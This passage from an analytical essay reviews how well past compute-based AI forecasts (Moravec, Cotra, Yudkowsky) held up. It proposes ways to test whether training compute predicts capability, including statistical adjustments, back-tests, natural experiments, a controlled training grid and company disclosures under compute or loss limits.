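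It does require the brute-force method to work, and Yudkowsky doubted it would. He guessed that GPT models scaled up with the training techniques of the time would level off at about the ability expected of GPT-4. So far this looks too pessimistic. GPT-4.5 scored about 11 ECI points above GPT-4 without reasoning training, although it also benefited from two years of better methods.

Yudkowsky conceded in his essay that if biology provides almost no information about the compute needed, it can't also show that Cotra's dates are too late. He kept both conclusions but based the second on his own expectation that researchers would find methods that need less compute.

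### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. Carlsmith lists a 2020 chip that did about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for roughly $10,000. If its price halved every two and a half years, the same speed would cost $1,000 in about 2028. Moravec counted instructions, and an instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

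However, cheap hardware didn't make a $1,000 computer as capable as a person. Moravec thought machines might not match people at everything until about 2048. He expected them to master chess and theorem proving before movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Machines did learn mathematics early, but they also learned early to converse fluently, which he had placed among the hardest skills.

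Training has also taken much more computation than Moravec's account suggested. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, GPT-4's estimated training computation would take over 6,000 years. Moravec was right about a measurable trend and about the usefulness of large training computers, but it seems partly a coincidence that AI advanced so much in the decade when he expected a cheap machine with the brain's computing power.

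Cotra's forecast now looks too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas growth was 10.7-fold by Epoch AI's figures. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch at 200%.

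Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered the rate because she expected progress on transformative AI to be slower than on a narrow benchmark. Using 1.7 unchanged would have closed only about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

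Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. A later model by Tom Davidson added AI's own contribution to research. Astral Codex Ten cites John Crox's recalculation of that model with Epoch's growth rates, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

The blog notes that 2030 matches current expectations, but nobody knows yet whether Cotra's compute requirement was right, because AI has not had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate is also uncertain, since estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

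Her anchors can at least be placed on the same scale as today's models. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and six years of growth at 10.7 times a year would bring effective compute to about 10²⁹, which is above the lifetime anchor and well below the short-task anchor. At the same rate, it would reach the short-task anchor in about 2029 and the medium-task anchor in about 2032. METR's time horizons now exceed a day, which suggests that short tasks alone were not the obstacle.

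Astral Codex Ten observes that Cotra's high and low anchors roughly cancel, so using only a human-brain anchor with tasks that take hours to days would barely change her result. This could mean that averaging worked or that the errors happened to balance. The anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so one of them would probably have been close to the answer anyway. Cotra deserves more credit for predicting that larger training runs would keep producing more capable models, a prediction that did not depend on the comparison with brains.

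Yudkowsky was right that progress would be faster than Cotra's median implied. He gave few dates, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. His reasons have held up only in part. He expected researchers either to find a new approach or to reach human-level AI soon with the existing one, and so far most of the progress has come from neural networks trained in similar ways. Reasoning models are a partial exception, because they gain ability from reinforcement learning and from compute used at run time, neither of which Cotra's model treated separately. It is debatable whether they amount to a new approach, but they raised capability faster than her training-compute forecast could have predicted.

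## What evidence could test these claims

The forecasts based on the brain are hard to judge because each concerns a one-time event, the arrival of machines that match people. The four claims about compute concern hundreds of models, so researchers can test them now if they first state which results would count against each claim.

### Results that would count

Claim (a), that models with more compute tend to be more capable, only describes a pattern, so testing it doesn't require knowing the cause. The test needs a fair sample of models and reliable compute figures, and the claim fails if the models with more compute score no higher.

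Claim (b) is causal, so testing it requires a developer to add compute, change nothing else, and check whether the model achieves more goals. If the extra compute lowered the loss but the model achieved no more goals, (b) would be false. If it helped only on the kinds of task used in training, (b) would hold only for those kinds of task.

Claim (c) should be tested against a simpler forecast that extends the trend in past scores over time and uses no compute figures. Compute is worth including only if it gives smaller errors than this date-based forecast. A fair test would use models whose developers and methods were not represented in the data used to fit the formula.

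Nobody can test (d) until a limit or a reward exists. It holds if, after that, a model with a given value of the measure is about as capable as the earlier trend implied.

### Compute and the calendar

Most of the evidence on (b) compares models that companies have already released. Newer models usually have more compute, so these comparisons can be misleading. For example, METR's time horizons follow a line with a slope of 0.694 when plotted against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. Ten times the compute therefore goes with tasks 10^0.694 ≈ 5 times as long.

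That looks like a large effect. But training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 19 months, and horizons up to 2025 doubled about every seven months. In 19 months they would grow by a factor of

2^(19/7) ≈ 6.6

A slope of about this size would therefore appear even if compute contributed nothing and all the improvement came from better methods introduced over the same months.

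The horizons correlated better with release date than with compute. With only GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the line fits more closely and the factor falls to 3.2, but each of these four models was both newer and larger than the one before, so the effect of compute can't be separated from that of release date. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon, so something other than compute must explain the difference.

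The usual remedy is to adjust for date with a partial correlation:

r(h, c given d) = (r_hc − r_hd × r_cd) / √((1 − r_hd²)(1 − r_cd²))

Here h is the logarithm of the horizon, c is the logarithm of compute, d is the release date, and each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose the horizon correlates at 0.90 with compute and 0.95 with date. If compute and date correlate at 0.95, the partial correlation between horizon and compute, holding date fixed, is about −0.03, so compute explains almost nothing that date doesn't. If they correlate at 0.85, it is 0.56. With a dozen models, a measured correlation of 0.95 has a 95% interval from about 0.83 to 0.99, which includes 0.85, so the data can't distinguish these cases.

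### Narrow samples and bad figures

Date can also beat compute because of which models people compare. Studies of progress often keep only frontier models, and at any one time these have similar amounts of compute. If the spread of log-compute shrinks to a fraction k of what it was, a correlation r becomes

r′ = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 1/4, this is 0.225/0.49, or about 0.46. The share of variation that compute explains drops from 81% to 21%, although compute affects each model exactly as before. The share drops because compute varies less while the other differences between models are as large as ever.

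The formula assumes that researchers choose models by their compute. Choosing the top scorers instead adds a further distortion. A small model then gets into the sample only if its methods were unusually good, which makes compute look less useful than it is.

The compute figures in Epoch AI's data also contain errors, with 90% ranges that run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31. If the errors are random, they reduce the correlation to √(V/(V + E)) times its true value, where V is the variance of true log-compute and E is the variance of the errors. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.9 among models whose compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

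| Sample | Exact figures | Right to within a factor of 3 | Right to within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Frontier models (a quarter of the spread) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

A strong relationship can almost disappear in this way. Release dates are known to the day, so a model's release date may be a better proxy for its true compute than a poor estimate is.

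Outsiders' errors in estimating training compute aren't always random. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure, he thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶. He had assumed 8-bit arithmetic and now suspects 16-bit, which is slower. A FLOP count doesn't distinguish between the two. If outsiders make the same mistake about every model from one company, averaging over its models won't remove it.

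### Changing one thing at a time

Training one method at many scales separates the effect of scale from that of date, because researchers can train all the models in the same month. The scaling experiments of 2020 did this but measured only loss, which changes more regularly with scale than performance on individual tasks does. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on some.

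The opposite design holds compute fixed and varies everything else, which measures how much of the variation in results compute does not explain. Patel and Han did this with a grid of data and model recipes, and they attributed more of the saving to data. However, their largest runs used only a millionth of the compute set as the EU's threshold.

### Predicting new models from old ones

In a back-test, researchers hide some known results, fit a formula to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports a back-test by David Owen on models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen used a scaling law to convert each model's size and amount of training text into the least compute that could have reached the same loss. He then fitted an S-curve to the scores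 of the smaller models and extended it to the larger ones.

Predictions from the curve one order of magnitude ahead were off by an average of 6 percentage points for overall scores on two broad collections of tasks. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had an error under 10%, but a few were far off, especially multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs scores that have already begun to rise, because scores near zero don't show where the steep part of the curve begins.

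The result supports a modest version of (c). However, Owen held out the models with the most compute rather than the newest ones. A forecaster in 2023 looking ahead to 2026 had to predict methods that didn't exist yet, and this test doesn't include that difficulty.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) splits its 38 models by date and compares forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on release date, as (c) calls for. The figures are typical errors in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

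| What they predicted | Error using compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of all models | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Scores of frontier models, directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Frontier scores, by first predicting an index of general capability | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Frontier scores, by first predicting users' ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Compute was clearly a better predictor than the date across all the models, which included small and large ones of similar age. At the frontier, the best method used the date. This shows that knowing a model's compute may add little to forecasts about the frontier. It doesn't show that compute matters less there, because frontier models span a narrow range of compute and the result would be expected for that reason alone. There were also few frontier models, and some test windows lasted only two months.

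Testing a forecast over a short period can miss the most important errors. Epoch AI found that the record ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. A straight line fitted to the previous two years would have predicted only a little over half of the improvement in the next two. A formula based on training compute would have done better only if compute had also begun to grow faster.

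More flexible methods can reduce the error without solving this problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network trained to extend the score curves of open models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. But the network needs a model's earlier scores, so it can't predict anything about a model before that model's training has begun.

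### Predictions on the record

Researchers running a back-test already know the results, so they can try several methods until one works. Pimpale and colleagues reported trying six. Publishing a prediction before the models exist prevents researchers from choosing a method to fit known results.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and committed to checking them against future models. The curves use benchmark scores, not compute, as their input, so even fully accurate predictions would be only indirect evidence for (c).

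In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and agents with a simple set-up would solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was close but slightly too high. The benchmark may explain some of the gap, because its tests reject some correct solutions. The forecast is a weak test of (c) because it used only release dates, as most frontier developers had stopped publishing their compute.

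A useful registered forecast would state the compute, the test, the token budget and a range of scores, along with a prediction based on the date alone. It would also have to be possible to prove wrong. Pachocki's forecast of "transformative" abilities probably doesn't meet that standard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him admitting that he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

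### Export controls and other accidents

When economists can't run an experiment, they look for an outside event that changes one thing for some people and not for others. Chip export controls seem like a promising event of this kind. In October 2022, the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. If compute drives capability, Chinese models should have fallen behind their earlier trend.

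DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known result. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. Training used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, yet DeepSeek V3 was the better model. This does not refute (b), although it can seem to.

The chip export controls are a weak experiment for several reasons. The H800 did most arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the first round of controls cut compute less than intended. Chinese companies could also use chips they had stockpiled or rent them abroad. Above all, the experiment requires that the controls affected capability only through compute, and they probably didn't, since a shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to find efficient methods. The controls also began weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which changed every laboratory's plans.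 Finally, although the controls affected many companies, they were a single shock to one country, so the effective sample size is closer to one than to the number of companies.

Differences in timing between companies may be more useful. nostalgebraist points out that the growth rate of Anthropic's ECI scores doubled, as OpenAI's had, but only in late 2025. One explanation is that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If so, a third developer should show a similar doubling when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning. But the companies chose when to adopt it, and by late 2025 coding agents may also have been speeding up Anthropic's research.

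机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This is another unplanned experiment, but the effect of a six-week delay will be too small to detect. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

### A grid of models

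Natural experiments are weak evidence because several things change at once. A laboratory could vary them separately by training a model for each combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute levels, then testing each model on every task with several compute budgets.

Suppose the developer pretrains four base models on 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, using the same recipe and text sources. The developer then makes four versions of each, one with no reinforcement learning and the others with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Testing each of these 16 models at three inference budgets gives 48 combinations. The budgets should be in FLOP, because generating a million tokens takes more compute with a large model than with a small one.

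The tasks should be new, so that they appear in no model's training data, and come from many fields, including some that the reinforcement learning did not cover. They should range from an hour to several weeks of skilled work, since tasks that every small model fails would not reveal a slope. Judges who don't know which model did the work would score its results by whether people could use the software for a month, or whether an experiment gave the same answer when repeated. With 100 tasks per combination, a rise from 50% to 69%, about what Mertens and colleagues' regression implies for ten times the compute, would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Scoring all 4,800 pieces of work at an hour each would take ten judges about three months, plus the wait for slower results.

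Several disputes would then come down to comparisons within the grid.

| View | What its supporters should expect |
|---|---|
| Total training compute tracks capability | A model with 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and 10²³ of reinforcement learning does about as well as one with the two figures swapped, since both total 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining loss tracks capability (Pachocki) | At each level of reinforcement learning, models rank in the order of their losses, and a small base model can't catch up through more reinforcement learning |
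| Loss misses much of what matters (Kaplan) | A smaller base model with heavy reinforcement learning overtakes a larger one with little |
| Capability is many separate skills | Reinforcement learning helps in the fields it covered and hardly anywhere else |
| Benchmarks exaggerate progress | Each tenfold increase in compute adds much more on ordinary benchmarks than on the new tasks |

The results would probably be mixed, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how large a difference counts. They could also fit a formula to the results from the three smaller base models and register its predictions for the largest. That would test (c) within one recipe. Testing it across recipes would require repeating part of the grid a year or two later with newer methods.

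The training would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips may reach only about 12% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 40% in pretraining, because the model generates its practice answers token by token. At those speeds, the grid would take around 18 million H100-hours, or $36 million at $2 an hour. That is expensive for a university but much cheaper than training a leading model. Anthropic already has something like one row of the grid, since it post-trained four models of different sizes at about the same time.

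### What companies would have to publish

Much of the evidence may already exist inside companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to disclose some of it, including their losses, though both acknowledge that this helps competitors. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks the subject has become too important to keep secret. Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its losses too, and argues that trends within one company's models are useful even before anyone can compare companies.

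To test the four claims, outsiders would also need:

- the training compute of each model, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the writing of synthetic data, and the number format and chip-hours for each
- which finished models share a base model
- the date on which training ended, since release can come months later (in August 2026 Anthropic already had an unreleased model whose loss was within 0.001 of Fable 5.2's)
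- loss per character on a text that an outside body chooses
- the token budget, tools and number of attempts behind each score
- results for models that the company trained and never released, because a sample of successes makes every method look reliable

Companies might refuse to publish all of this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check the figures and publish only the fitted slopes.

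### When the measure becomes a limit

Even perfect results on (a), (b) and (c) would leave (d) open. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to influence it. Developers may distort the number or shift their effort to work that isn't measured, but a limit can also become outdated without anyone trying to avoid it.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP shows why deliberate avoidance is hard to distinguish from the effect of better methods. McCandlish says that relying on that figure alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside the rules, as IT之家 reports. Better methods would have brought capable models below the threshold even if no developer was trying to avoid it, but avoidance should produce a cluster of models just under it. If log-compute were evenly spread between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, about 10% of the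 models in that range would lie above 8 × 10²⁵. A share of 30%, with no such cluster before the law took effect, would be good evidence that developers were deliberately staying under the threshold. Detecting a cluster requires exact compute figures, because "below 10²⁶" doesn't show how close a model came to the threshold.

The best sign that developers were getting around a limit on loss would be a faster rise in capability among models with the same loss. Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 ECI points a year for open-weight models is a baseline. If the rate climbed to 12 among developers who had accepted the limit and stayed near 7 among the rest, the first group would probably have moved their effort into later stages of training. A general improvement in reinforcement learning would raise both rates.

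Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they look closer to any common limit on loss per token. A developer near the limit could switch to longer tokens, which would raise its loss per token, and give a sound engineering reason for the change. Auditors who also recorded loss per character would see that it had stayed the same.

The clearest evidence might come only when a cap ends. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods under a cap and save them for later. If those methods became three times as efficient during a year-long cap, the first large run afterwards would have three times the effective compute from the same chips. A sudden jump in capability then would mean that the cap had held back the models while the companies' ability to build better ones kept growing.
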